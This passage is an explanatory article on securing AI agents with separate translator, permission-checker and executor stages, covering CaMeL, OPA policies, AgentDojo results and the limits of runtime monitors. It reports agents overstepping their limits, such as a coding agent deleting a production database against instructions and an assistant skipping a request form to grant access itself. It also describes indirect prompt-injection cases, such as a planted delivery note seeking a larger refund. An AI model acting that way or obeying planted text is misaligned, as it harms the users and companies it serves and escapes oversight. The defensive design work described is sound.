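# Translators, permission checkers and executors for AI agents, and how they fail

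## The pipeline and the ideas behind it

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses actions and other software carries them out. The actions might include reading an inbox, looking up an order or moving money. In the simplest agents, the model's output goes straight to the software that acts. Some developers put stages in between. A translator turns the user's request into a structured action with a name and arguments. A permission checker decides whether this user, through this agent, may take that action on that object now. This includes a legality check, which decides whether the applicable law allows the action. An executor, which is ordinary deterministic code, then carries out the actions that pass.

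In this arrangement the language model only proposes actions, and it has no passwords or keys that would let it act alone. The idea is much older than language models. Designers of shared computers in the 1970s had to assume that a program running on their machine might be hostile, and most of the vocabulary used for agents comes from them.

### One request, followed through

For example, an employee at an online shop in Berlin might type this request to the company's assistant: "Refund this customer 120 euros, and send the order record to our processor in the United States." The employee is allowed to refund up to 200 euros. In EU data protection law, a "processor" is a company that handles personal data on another company's behalf.

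The translator is a language model with a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. Its output here is two tool calls, which are structured instructions asking software to do something:

```
issue_refund(order="ORD-58213", amount=120.00, currency="EUR",
             pay_to="original_payment_method")
send_record(record="ORD-58213", recipient="processor-us-014",
            purpose="refund_handling")
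```

The model had to work out which order the employee meant, pick one company from the supplier list and assume that the money should go back to the card that paid. The calls use system identifiers instead of names. Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, recommends this in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, because an identifier stays accurate when somebody changes a display name. If two objects match the request, his agent asks the user to choose. Neither call contains the employee's identity. The surrounding software adds it from the signed-in session, because a model could write any name into such a field.

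The text of the calls is not enough to judge them by. The two checks need facts from elsewhere in the company:

| Fact | Used by | Usual source |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking, and through which agent | Permission checker | Sign-in session |
| The employee's refund limit (200 euros) | Permission checker | Staff directory or policy file |
| What the customer paid, and any earlier refund | Permission checker | Payment ledger |
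| Whether this employee may send order records outside the company | Permission checker | Access rules |
| Which personal data the record contains | Legality check | Data catalogue |
| Whether the recipient has signed a processing contract | Legality check | Contract register |
| The legal ground for sending the data to the United States | Legality check | Contract register, current law |
| Whether the recipient needs every field for this purpose | Legality check | Human judgement, written down beforehand |

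The refund is easier to check than the transfer. The amount is below the limit, so the call passes if the ledger shows a payment of at least 120 euros with no earlier refund. The transfer must comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The GDPR allows personal data to leave the EU only on certain grounds, such as a European Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately, or contract clauses that the Commission has approved. The EU's highest court has twice struck down adequacy decisions for the United States, so the right answer can change without any change to the checker's code.

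The permission checker judges each call separately, so someone must decide in advance whether half of the request should go ahead if the refund passes and the transfer fails.

The executor then acts. In Vuppala's design, it reads the approved details from the stored record and ignores anything the agent says about them. It confirms that the person is still eligible and uses a credential that the agent never sees. If a request goes through but the response times out, an identical retry returns the original tracking number and creates nothing new. In the Berlin shop example, this stops the customer from getting 240 euros.

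### Guidance and checks

A developer could leave out the checker and write the 200-euro limit into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. This would work most of the time, but a rule in the prompt is only guidance. It is more text for the model to process, which makes some outputs more likely than others but can't prevent the next tool call from carrying an amount of 900. A check is enforced outside the model, for example by code that compares the amount field with the limit after the model has finished, and it gives the same result whatever text led up to the call.

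Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls the first kind "Pretty Please" enforcement. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent deleted a production database after its user had clearly told it to change nothing. An agent can overstep without any attacker, and Vuppala saw a milder case while testing an assistant his team had built to file access requests. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and that a deadline was near, and within seconds the assistant skipped the request form and tried to grant the access itself.

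Baracaldo distinguishes hard enforcement, which is deterministic, from soft enforcement, which relies on a model and may fail, and also separates concrete rules from fuzzy ones. A refund limit is concrete, so enforcing it softly gives up a guarantee that hard enforcement would provide. A rule against flattering users has no precise definition and can only be enforced softly, so Baracaldo does not conclude that every rule belongs in code. Prompts are useful for both kinds of rule, because even with a hard refund limit, a model that has the limit in its instructions will propose fewer refunds that the checker has to refuse.

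Law fits this scheme badly. Baracaldo excludes regulations such as the GDPR from the policies a machine can currently enforce directly, because people must first break regulations down into requirements. For the Berlin transfer, a lawyer and an engineer might reduce several articles of the GDPR to a few yes-or-no tests, such as whether signed clauses are on file. The machine can run those tests reliably, but whether passing them means obeying the law depends on how well the lawyer and engineer did their work.

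### Hidden instructions and borrowed authority

The risk of attack strengthens the case for outside checks. A language model receives its instructions and its working material as one stream of text, with no dependable marker between them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) named the resulting attack indirect prompt injection. An attacker plants instructions in material that the model will later retrieve, and the model follows them. The attacker needs no access to the conversation. In the Berlin shop, the customer could type a delivery note into the order form that asks for a larger refund to a different account. The assistant would read the note even if the employee never opened it.

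Newer models resist such text better than older ones did, but not completely. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a large public test of indirect injection, the Gray Swan arena, in which all 13 leading models complied with some attacks, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% over 272,000 attacks. Even at the lowest rate, the model complies with one attempt in 200, which is poor protection for a payment system if an attacker can try again just by sending another email.

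A misled model causes a loss through the authority behind it. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in its home directory so that it could save usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the billing information was lost.

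Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who started it and its own licence, and no way to specify which one it was using for which file. He considered having the compiler reject the billing file's name, but the directory held other sensitive files. Rejecting the whole directory would have blocked users who had a legitimate reason to write there. He preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each identify an object and carry the right to use it. A user who wants debugging output must then give the compiler a token for the destination, and a user without rights to the billing file has no token for it.

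An assistant that runs on a shared administrator account is in the compiler's position. It can refund any amount to anyone, and the payment system identifies only that account. If the checker tests the assistant's permissions instead of the Berlin employee's, it will approve a 900-euro refund that the employee isn't allowed to make. Vuppala adds that the log shows only a service account, so nobody can reconstruct afterwards who wanted the change or who approved it.

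### The reference monitor

A 1972 planning study for the US Air Force described the standard form of such a checker, called a reference monitor. It compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what the program's user may do. The study required the monitor to be tamper-proof, to run on every attempt, and to be small enough to analyse and test completely.

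All three apply to agents. The first fails if the agent can edit the policy file. The second fails if the company also gave the assistant a general database tool that can alter the payment ledger, however good the check on refunds is. The third is a serious objection to using another language model as the checker. The Air Force study ruled out a commercial operating system of its day because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify, and nobody knows how to verify a model with billions of learned parameters.

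*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) turned this kind of thinking into eight design principles, two of which come up constantly in work on agents. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. It also calls for caution about saving approvals to avoid repeated checks, because the system must update them when someone's authority changes. Least privilege means that each program and user works with the smallest set of rights the job needs. The Berlin assistant's refund tool should have no access to payroll, and the credential for refunds should not work for exporting records.

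Under a third principle from the same list, fail-safe defaults, designers specify what is allowed and refuse everything else. Mistakes in a list of permissions tend to show up quickly because someone can't do their work, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed.

### What the pipeline must trust

A checker outside the model moves trust to other components, so it helps to list them. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) assumes that five things are sound: the monitor, its policy, the code of the tools, the software that tracks data from untrusted sources, and the channel through which people give approval. It excludes attacks on these from its analysis. In the Berlin example, the checker also relies on identity data and business records. If the staff directory shows a limit of 2,000 euros instead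 of 200, even a flawless checker will approve a refund of 1,900 euros.

The model and everything it reads are not on the list. Aljumaily and colleagues even consider a fully compromised model, one that always obeys the attacker and tries every variation it can. A sound pipeline should still prevent any forbidden action from running. The assistant may still fail at its task, because it is useless without a reliable translator.

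This guarantee does not cover intent. The permission checker tests whether an action is allowed, not whether the employee asked for it. If the translator writes 190 where the employee typed 120, or picks another customer with the same surname, the call breaks no rule as long as the selected customer's payment was large enough. Aljumaily and colleagues set the stricter goal that no action with side effects may differ from what the user's request authorises, and they treat that request as the only trusted statement of intent. But the request is in ordinary language, and the pipeline relies on the untrusted model to interpret it.

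Designers narrow the gap in two main ways. Some, as in the CaMeL design, fix the plan from the user's words before the model reads any outside material. Others show the user the exact call and wait for approval. In Vuppala's version, each confirmation covers one agent, one account, one object and one action, and expires if unused. He adds that the record is worthless if an agent can press its own approve button, so confirming riskier actions should require something the agent cannot produce, such as a fingerprint. This approach depends on the approval channel and on the person reading what is on the screen.

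### Measuring attacks and usefulness

Experiments on these systems mostly report two numbers, usually defined as in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Attack success rate is the share of attack cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking. Aljumaily and colleagues use a broader test, counting an attack as successful if it causes any unauthorised side effect, so their rates can't be compared directly with AgentDojo's.

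Neither number means much alone, since an agent that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a language model for cybersecurity, tests guards on 32 tasks with two fixed attacks each. One guard cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but it also cut completed benign tasks from 23 to 13 out of 32. With another guard, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 benign tasks. A filter built on fixed text patterns stopped all 64 attacks, but the agent finished only 18 of 64 tasks while under attack, compared with 42 without a guard.

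AgentDojo, the test suite, gives an agent simulated office, messaging, travel and banking accounts and sets it ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill. Some of the material the agent reads contains injected instructions. Code then checks the agent's answer and the final state of the accounts to decide whether the user's task and the attacker's goal succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. Their first version had 97 tasks and 629 pairings of a task with an attack. The later version that *SecOPD* (2026) used has 949 pairings, of which 560 come from the office suite and 144 from banking, so email and calendar tasks affect an overall score more than banking tasks do.

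τ²-bench, from Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, casts the agent as customer service for a shop, an airline or a phone company, with a written policy to follow and a second language model playing the customer. Scoring rests mainly on the state in which the conversation leaves the records, for example whether the customer's phone service works again. It has no attacker. In its predecessor, τ-bench, the policy goes into the system prompt, as Baracaldo notes, which means that the score there measures how far guidance gets without a check. The simulated customers also make mistakes of their own: Barres and colleagues report an error rate of 40% in the shop setting, with 12% critical errors, and of 16% in the phone setting, with 6% critical errors.

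Both suites are now weaker tests of current models. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, *aiAuthZ* (2026) found that two current models already resisted the standard attack with no defence. Adding a strict list of permitted payees cut clean utility from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. The test had only 20 pairings per condition, and the checker also stopped seven calls that served the attacker's goals. *AutoDojo* (2026) shows why a low score on the fixed attack is weak evidence of security. A filter reduced that attack's success rate to zero on a recent model but lowered clean utility by 35.1 points, and attacks tailored to the defence still succeeded 8.2% of the time. For customer service, *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) reports that one model scored between 0.82 and 0.94 in nearly every setting of a corrected τ²-bench, but between 0.28 and 0.61 on harder tasks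 of the same kind.

### Where failure can enter

The Berlin request can go wrong at seven places, and the stage at fault determines which repair has any chance of working.

- Translation: the model picks the wrong order, or takes "the order record" to mean the customer's whole file.
- Policy: the company meant 200 euros per customer per month, and the engineer coded 200 euros per refund.
- Facts: the contract register still lists a processing contract that lapsed in the spring.
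- Interpretation: the checker reads an amount of 12000 as cents, and the payment service reads it as euros.
- Timing: a colleague refunds the same order after the check and before the payment.
- Missing checks: a second tool can change the ledger without passing through the checker at all.
- Harm that the policy permits: the refund is within every limit and goes to a customer with no claim to it. In simulations by Aljumaily and colleagues, what remained behind their strictest monitor was of this type, such as a false statement in a report that the agent was allowed to write, or a phishing link in an email that it was allowed to send.

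## Published designs for the translator, the checker and the executor

A typical agent proposes one tool call at a time. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes the loop. The software gives the model the developer's instructions, the user's request, and every earlier call with its result. The model returns either another tool call or a final answer. If it returns a call, the software runs it, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again.

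This makes the agent flexible, because each step can depend on the one before. The Berlin assistant can look up a customer, find two open orders and ask which one the employee means. But any text the agent has accumulated can influence the next call, and by default the agent may call any of its tools at any step. A planted delivery note can therefore influence where the model sends the refund.

Kim and colleagues also describe a less obvious problem. A user asks an agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it, and the search returns an attacker's guide. The attacker doesn't have to override the user's request, because the user asked the agent to do what the guide says.

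### Translators with less freedom

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents can give reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They describe six designs that restrict what an agent can do once it has read untrusted text.

The most restrictive design is the action selector. The model reads the request, picks from a fixed menu of actions and may fill in a template. It never sees what the action returned, so an instruction hidden in an order record can't reach it. Refunds suit this design well, since almost every refund request has the same few parts.

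The drawback of this design is that somebody has to anticipate every request. In one of the paper's cases, a furniture shop's chatbot compares each message with a list of approved requests and runs the closest match, so it refuses reasonable requests that nobody put on the list. For an assistant that searches a user's files, the developers would do most of the work by writing the commands, and the model's ability to search loosely would go largely unused. A list of approved requests also doesn't determine who may make which request. A customer could still ask the chatbot to return somebody else's order, so the shop must tie each session to that customer's own data.

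A plan-first translator, which the paper calls plan-then-execute, can handle more. The model writes its list of calls before it reads any outside material, and the software lets it make only those calls. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the model plans to read the calendar and then send one email to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can change the body of the email.

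Having the whole plan at the start also helps the checker. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) points out that software can test a complete plan against policy before any of it runs. In the Berlin shop, the checker would receive the refund and the data transfer together and could hold back the refund if the transfer was going to fail.

The design works badly when a later step depends on an earlier result. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a database assistant, which can no longer check whether the rows it fetched answer the question. The tools on a fixed list may also be enough to do damage. An assistant that has committed to finding and moving files can still be misled into copying sensitive ones to a public network drive.

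### CaMeL, step by step

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, proposed a stricter separation between two models in 2023. A privileged model plans and can use tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text. The privileged model never reads that text. It can refer to the quarantined model's results only by variable name and can't see their content.

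Google DeepMind's CaMeL builds on this design and fixes a flaw in it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the flaw with a request to send Bob a document when Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, it may return the attacker's address instead, and the privileged model will send the document there even though it never read the malicious text.

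Suppose the Berlin employee types, "For order ORD-58213, refund the amount the customer asks for in her last email." CaMeL would handle this in five steps.

1. The privileged model reads the request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
email  = get_last_email(order="ORD-58213")
amount = ask_quarantined_model("What refund does she ask for?",
                               email, output=Decimal)
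issue_refund(order="ORD-58213", amount=amount, currency="EUR",
             pay_to="original_payment_method")
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email without showing it to the privileged model.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an amount. The interpreter accepts only a number here.
4. The interpreter records that `amount` came from `email`, and that `email` came from a customer. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities. They record a value's source and who may read it, unlike Hardy's access tokens of the same name.
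5. Before each call, the interpreter applies a policy to the arguments and their tags. The shop might accept any amount that came from the employee or the payment ledger, and ask the employee to confirm one that came from an email.

The design therefore protects control flow and data separately. The email may affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this control-flow integrity. The policies in step 5 cover the data when a permitted call carries a value that an attacker chose.

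### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL solves 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, according to *ConfGuard* (2026), a paper on agents for industrial maintenance. CaMeL's developers report 84% for an undefended agent. The seven-point loss is modest on average but varies a lot.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with its policies switched off and then on. They compared it with Randori, their own agent, which also tracks where values come from. Each agent tried 16 tasks three times.

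| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without attack | Successful attacks in scored runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

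Writing the plan first stopped most of the attacks. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a task with an attack, the attack needed a tool or file that would never appear in the program for that task. CaMeL's policies stopped the few attacks that remained, but they also blocked nearly half of the tasks that were otherwise completed. These results don't show that a bank can safely leave the policies off, because the attacks were AgentDojo's standard ones and nobody had tailored them to CaMeL. With only 16 tasks, the margins of error are wide, and Garby and colleagues have an interest in their own system doing better.

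Randori completes more tasks because its plan, written before the agent reads anything, can allow a particular untrusted value. Without that option, its score on MiMo-v2.5 fell from 31 to 26. But both successful attacks on Randori used a value that the plan had allowed.

A weaker model may fail simply because its program stops too early. CaMeL requires the model to write one complete program in advance. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined the tasks that CaMeL left unfinished when it ran on MiniMax-M2.7. The programs were valid, but they usually fetched the bill or the emails and then stopped without making the payment or giving an answer. The attacks failed too, so attack success rates alone would make this look like a good result.

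Designers may not need a separate planner. Kim and colleagues keep the step-by-step loop but replace untrusted data with an identification number and pass the data to a second agent with fewer rights. On AgentDojo, the share of tasks completed securely rose from 27.84% to 55.67%. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) also keeps a single loop. The model writes code, and a compiler rejects any code that could send protected data somewhere it isn't allowed to go. The system's scores on AgentDojo are close to CaMeL's.

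### What CaMeL's guarantee excludes

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so if the user pastes in text from a stranger's email, the privileged model reads that text as an instruction. CaMeL also can't catch a translation error, such as a wrong order number in the privileged model's program.

Its developers also exclude payments whose details come from a document. In one AgentDojo task, the agent has to follow the payment instructions in a file, which the attacker replaces. Both successful attacks on Randori came from a task of this kind. The Berlin request above has the same weakness. The employee asked for whatever amount is in the customer's email, so an inflated amount still matches the request, and only a limit, a ledger check or a person can catch it.

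In a similar task, with CaMeL's policies off, the privileged model was told to follow a file's instructions precisely. It unexpectedly wrote a program that read each instruction and called the matching tool. The plan was fixed, as the design requires, but the file's instructions determined which tools the program called.

CaMeL's tracking has gaps. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter marks a variable as secret if a branch that depends on a secret changes it, but not if the program skips the branch, even though the unchanged value then reveals the secret condition. They also found that inserting an untrusted value into a longer string made it trusted, and that CaMeL's loop for repairing failed programs runs outside the tracking. For Randori, they wrote an interpreter in which every value carries a label and used the proof assistant Lean to prove that this class of leak can't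 occur, whereas CaMeL has no comparable proof.

The guarantee also doesn't hold when an assistant is split into several agents that pass work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected a coordinator, a database agent and a messaging agent, each running CaMeL without data policies. The coordinator correctly treated a database record as untrusted, but then put its summary of the record into the sentence it sent to the messaging agent. That agent treats any incoming message as its user's request, so text planted in the record led it to email private data to an outsider. The fix is to send instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. The failure was rare on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, where attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels.

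Someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date. The CaMeL paper lists this as an important limitation, along with the risk that users who see too many confirmation requests will approve them all.

### The permission checker

CaMeL's interpreter both decides whether to allow a call and blocks it if not. Access control systems often split this work between two components. A policy decision point receives a description of the call and returns yes or no, and a policy enforcement point, which every call must pass through, applies that decision. A company can then change its rules without changing the software that handles the calls, and can test new rules against last month's requests. The weakness is that the decision is based only on a description, so the enforcement point has to make sure that the action it lets through is the one described.

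Here is a policy for the Berlin refund, written for Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source engine that evaluates such rules:

```
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.action == "issue_refund"
    input.currency == "EUR"
    input.amount > 0
    input.amount <= data.staff[input.user].refund_limit
    input.amount <= data.ledger[input.order].paid
    data.ledger[input.order].refunded == 0
    input.pay_to == "original_payment_method"
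}
```

Every line in the block must be true. The signed-in session supplies `input.user`, and the staff directory and payment ledger supply the entries that begin with `data`. The first line makes refusal the default, so if the staff directory has no entry for this employee, the comparison has no result and OPA refuses the refund. It also refuses the transfer to the United States, because nobody has written a rule for `send_record` yet.

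AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a rule language for agents in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. Other responses stop the agent, run a prepared action or tell the model to reconsider. Telling the model to reconsider is soft enforcement in Baracaldo's sense, because the model again chooses what to do.

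An AgentSpec rule acts only when its trigger and condition match, and AgentSpec allows any action that no rule matches. If the Berlin shop adds a tool for store credit and forgets to write a rule for it, AgentSpec lets the assistant issue credit without restriction, while the OPA policy blocks it. A developer can make AgentSpec deny by default, but only by writing a rule that runs before every action and stops any action not on a list of allowed ones.

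In tests with a simulated household robot, AgentSpec's rules reduced completed hazardous tasks to zero in all ten categories, while the share of safe tasks the robot finished fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. On a set of risky coding requests, the rules caught over 90% of unsafe executions. Wang and colleagues wrote these rules by hand from the dataset's descriptions of the risks, so the scores show that AgentSpec's language can express the rules, but are much weaker evidence of protection against dangers that nobody has described. AgentSpec also runs inside the agent's loop, where it intercepts the function that takes the next step, so it cannot block another program from calling a tool directly.

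Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, would ideally forbid every action that the user's request doesn't need, but they concede that nobody usually knows in advance which actions the request needs. Their checker, SEAgent, instead attaches fixed labels to agents, tools and databases, follows the flow of information between them, and blocks an action, allows it or asks the user depending on the path the information takes. Progent has a policy language for limiting tool calls to the least privilege a task needs, and *NOMOS* (2026) compiles a written company policy into checks on tool calls.

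### The executor

The executor should hold the credentials because the model might repeat anything in its context. A planted instruction could make it copy a payment key into an email. A model with its own key could also call the payment service directly, bypassing the checker. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) makes the same division, with the model proposing actions and the program that hosts it authorising their execution. Holding the keys concentrates risk in the executor, which becomes a confused deputy if it uses one powerful key for every employee.

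The executor should also accept only typed arguments, meaning values of a declared kind. In the refund call, the amount would be a positive decimal number of euros, the currency would come from a short list, and the order number would match one in the ledger. Declaring the unit prevents mix-ups between cents and euros.

Types also limit the effect of planted text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that collects a month's invoices. A separate model reads each file and may return only true or false, so at worst a malicious file is wrongly counted as an invoice. Types give little protection when an argument has to be free text, such as the body of an email.

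For the same reason, the executor shouldn't run commands that the model composes. A command is a small program, and text that looks like a file name can contain further instructions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even an assistant confined to a few commands may run arbitrary code if the software cleans its input badly. A safer executor has a fixed operation with slots for values, such as a prepared database query in which the model supplies only the order number.

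These restrictions make agents less general. A coding assistant, for example, is of little use if it can't run code it has just written. For such agents, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend a sandbox, an isolated environment with only the connections the job needs. The sandbox protects outside systems, but any data the code can read may still leak through the code's output.

### A gateway that puts the stages together

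InfoQ's *Building a Least-Privilege AI Agent Gateway for Infrastructure Automation* describes a translator, a checker and an executor in one system and includes much of the code. The system's agents manage cloud infrastructure, so a typical action is creating or changing servers according to a plan file.

The agent finds its only tool, `apply_infra`, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of describing tools to language models. The agent's call names a plan file, the file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) and the environment to change. The gateway checks that the arguments have the right types, takes the agent's identity from its login token and sends the details to OPA, which refuses by default. If OPA refuses, the agent gets an error and nothing runs. If OPA approves, the gateway puts a job in a queue, with a key that identifies repeats of the same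 request. The agent never holds an infrastructure credential. A separate program, the runner, picks up the job, creates a temporary workspace, applies the plan and deletes the workspace even if the job fails.

The policy has four rules. One agent may change every environment, and another may change all but the live one. The plan's hash must be on a register. The policy forbids plans whose file names mark them as destructive. Changes may happen only during working hours, Monday to Friday.

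The last rule shows how easily a policy's code can differ from its text. The article's text gives the hours as nine to five UTC, but its code reads the hour in New York and the day of the week in the server's local time zone. OPA applies the code as written, so it would reject a change at 10:00 UTC, which the written rule allows, and accept one at 20:00 UTC, which it forbids.

A more serious gap is that nothing in the printed code ties the approved hash to the files that run. The agent supplies the hash, OPA looks it up on the register, and the runner then applies whatever is in its own plan directory. The rule against destructive plans is similarly weak because it checks the file's name, not its contents. The article acknowledges that the hashes aren't bound to what the runner executes, and recommends a catalogue of signed plans for larger deployments. The runner would also have to compute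 the hash of the file it is about to apply and stop if it differs from the approved one.

The article presents the gateway as a reference implementation that runs on a local machine and is not hardened for production. For instance, the temporary workspaces don't yet restrict what the runner may do. The article reports that the gateway's controls held during local trials with deliberate policy violations. These trials are a useful check on the design, but they don't test it against a determined attacker. The article also sets operating targets, including a policy decision within 100 milliseconds, because teams will bypass a slow gateway.

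### Sharing actions across companies

Every company that builds such a pipeline has to define its own actions and turn the law into its own checks. *The Registry Vision*, a self-published web page from 2026, proposes that companies share this work. All agents would use the same action types for regulated matters such as medical advice or bank transfers. For each type, a certified endpoint in each jurisdiction would apply the local rules. The infrastructure, not the model, would normally determine which jurisdiction applies.

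For the Berlin shop, this could mean a common action for sending personal data abroad, with an endpoint that applies the GDPR. If a court struck down the legal basis for transfers to the United States, the endpoint's operator would change one set of rules, so thousands of shops wouldn't each have to notice the judgment.

It is an unevaluated proposal, and the page calls its schema hypothetical. The translator, a model, still has the hard task of deciding from each endpoint's description whether a request belongs there. If it misreads a request for legal advice as small talk, it may never call the legal endpoint. According to the page, the infrastructure would flag such a reply as a violation, but some component would then have to recognise legal advice in free text.

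## What theory says a checker can guarantee

Every design described so far depends on a component that monitors the actions an agent attempts and can block them. Fred Schneider worked out the limits of such components in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000).

Schneider studied a monitor that observes one run of a program step by step and can only stop the program before its next step. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. A safety property rules out some bad event, and any run that breaks it does so at a definite moment, after which nothing can undo the violation. "No employee refunds more than their limit" is a safety property. The first refund over the limit breaks it, and the record of the run up to that refund, called a finite prefix, is enough to prove the violation.

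The monitor has to decide from the prefix alone. Suppose every prefix of a bad run could still be continued into an acceptable run. Stopping the bad run at any point would then also stop acceptable runs that begin the same way, so a monitor that allows every acceptable run must let the bad one continue.

The rule "every approved refund eventually reaches the customer" is a liveness property. If the money hasn't arrived after a week, it may still arrive tomorrow, and stopping the agent only ensures that it never does. Adding a five-day deadline makes the rule a safety property, because a finite record is enough to detect a missed deadline. But a monitor that can only stop the agent still can't pay the customer, which takes a component that acts, such as an executor that retries a failed payment.

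A monitor also can't guarantee secrecy, but for a different reason. Suppose a supplier emails the Berlin assistant to ask whether the shop sold more than 1,000 lamps last month, and the assistant answers yes. If it would have answered yes whatever the sales were, the supplier has learned nothing. The monitor can't check this, because it sees only the run that happened. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the usual definition of secrecy, called noninterference, which requires that any two runs that differ only in their secrets look the same to the outsider. This is a property of sets of runs, so a record of a single run can't establish it.

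A monitor can enforce a stricter rule instead, such as "send nothing outside the company after reading sales data". That rule is a safety property and prevents this leak, but it also blocks replies that would have revealed nothing.

### The soundness condition

For the pipeline, the guarantee that matters can be written in one line. Let *a* be the action description that the translator produces, and let *s* be the current state of the company's systems, including what has already happened. *E(a, s)* is the set of effects that executing *a* really has, and *A(s)* is the set of effects that the policy and the user's request authorise. The checker is sound if, for every *a* and *s*:

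```
Check(a, s) = allow   ⟹   E(a, s) ⊆ A(s)
```

A checker is sound if every effect of every action it allows falls within what someone authorised. This condition doesn't restrict what the checker refuses, so a checker that refuses everything is sound.

The checker can't observe *E(a, s)*, because the action hasn't run yet. It works from its own reading of the description, which we can call *R(a, s)*, and tests whether that reading is within the authorised set. Soundness then depends on two inclusions:

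```
E(a, s) ⊆ R(a, s) ⊆ A(s)
```

The policy test checks the inclusion on the right. In an interpretation mismatch, the inclusion on the left fails because the executor produces an effect that the checker did not evaluate. In the earlier example, the checker reads an amount of 12000 as cents and the payment service reads it as euros, so *R* contains a payment of 120 euros and *E* contains one of 12,000. The shop loses the money even though the policy is correct and the checker applied it correctly.

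The condition allows the checker to expect more effects than the executor produces. The worst outcome is then an unnecessary refusal, so a cautious checker should overestimate. The infrastructure gateway's rule against destructive plans underestimated effects because it checked only the file's name. Shipped products have had mismatches too, for instance when a checker and the shell interpreted the same command differently.

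The most direct fix is to interpret the action only once. The software turns the model's text into a typed object, the checker approves that object, and the executor runs it without parsing the text again. This is easy for a refund with five fields, but for a shell command the checker would have to predict everything the shell might do with the text. Even when the checker and executor share an interpretation, the approval may no longer hold if *s* changes between the check and the execution.

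### Permitted steps that add up to a leak

Suppose the Berlin employee asks the assistant to send a new supplier "the documents in the lamps folder". The folder contains a confidential list of what other suppliers charge. The assistant makes three calls, and the checker allows each of them:

```
read_file("lamps/prices.xlsx")       the employee may read this file
create_archive("lamps", "lamps.zip") the employee may archive own folders
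share_link("lamps.zip", to="new-supplier")
                                     lamps.zip has no "confidential" label
```

The new supplier can now see its competitors' prices, even though no single rule failed. The archive is a new file, so the label on the price list didn't carry over to it.

The checker violates the soundness condition at the third call. The call's effects depend on the state *s*, which by then includes an archive made from a confidential file, but the checker judged the link without considering where the archive came from. Dongol proves a small case of the same problem. An agent with only one of two tools, one for reading an inbox and one for fetching web pages, leaks nothing to an attacker, but an agent with both can leak the user's account number. A company therefore can't establish that an agent is safe by approving its tools one at a time.

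Schneider's theorem does allow a monitor to enforce a substitute rule, "never share a file derived from a confidential one." This rule is a safety property because a violation can be detected at the moment of sharing. The monitor only has to record where the file came from.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a checker with this kind of memory, called FORGE and first circulated as PCAS. It records every message, tool call and tool result as a point in a graph, and links each one to the later events that it may have influenced. Before an action runs, FORGE turns the relevant part of the graph into a list of facts and applies rules written in Datalog, a logic language that began in database research. These rules, adapted from the paper, would catch the archive:

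```
HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
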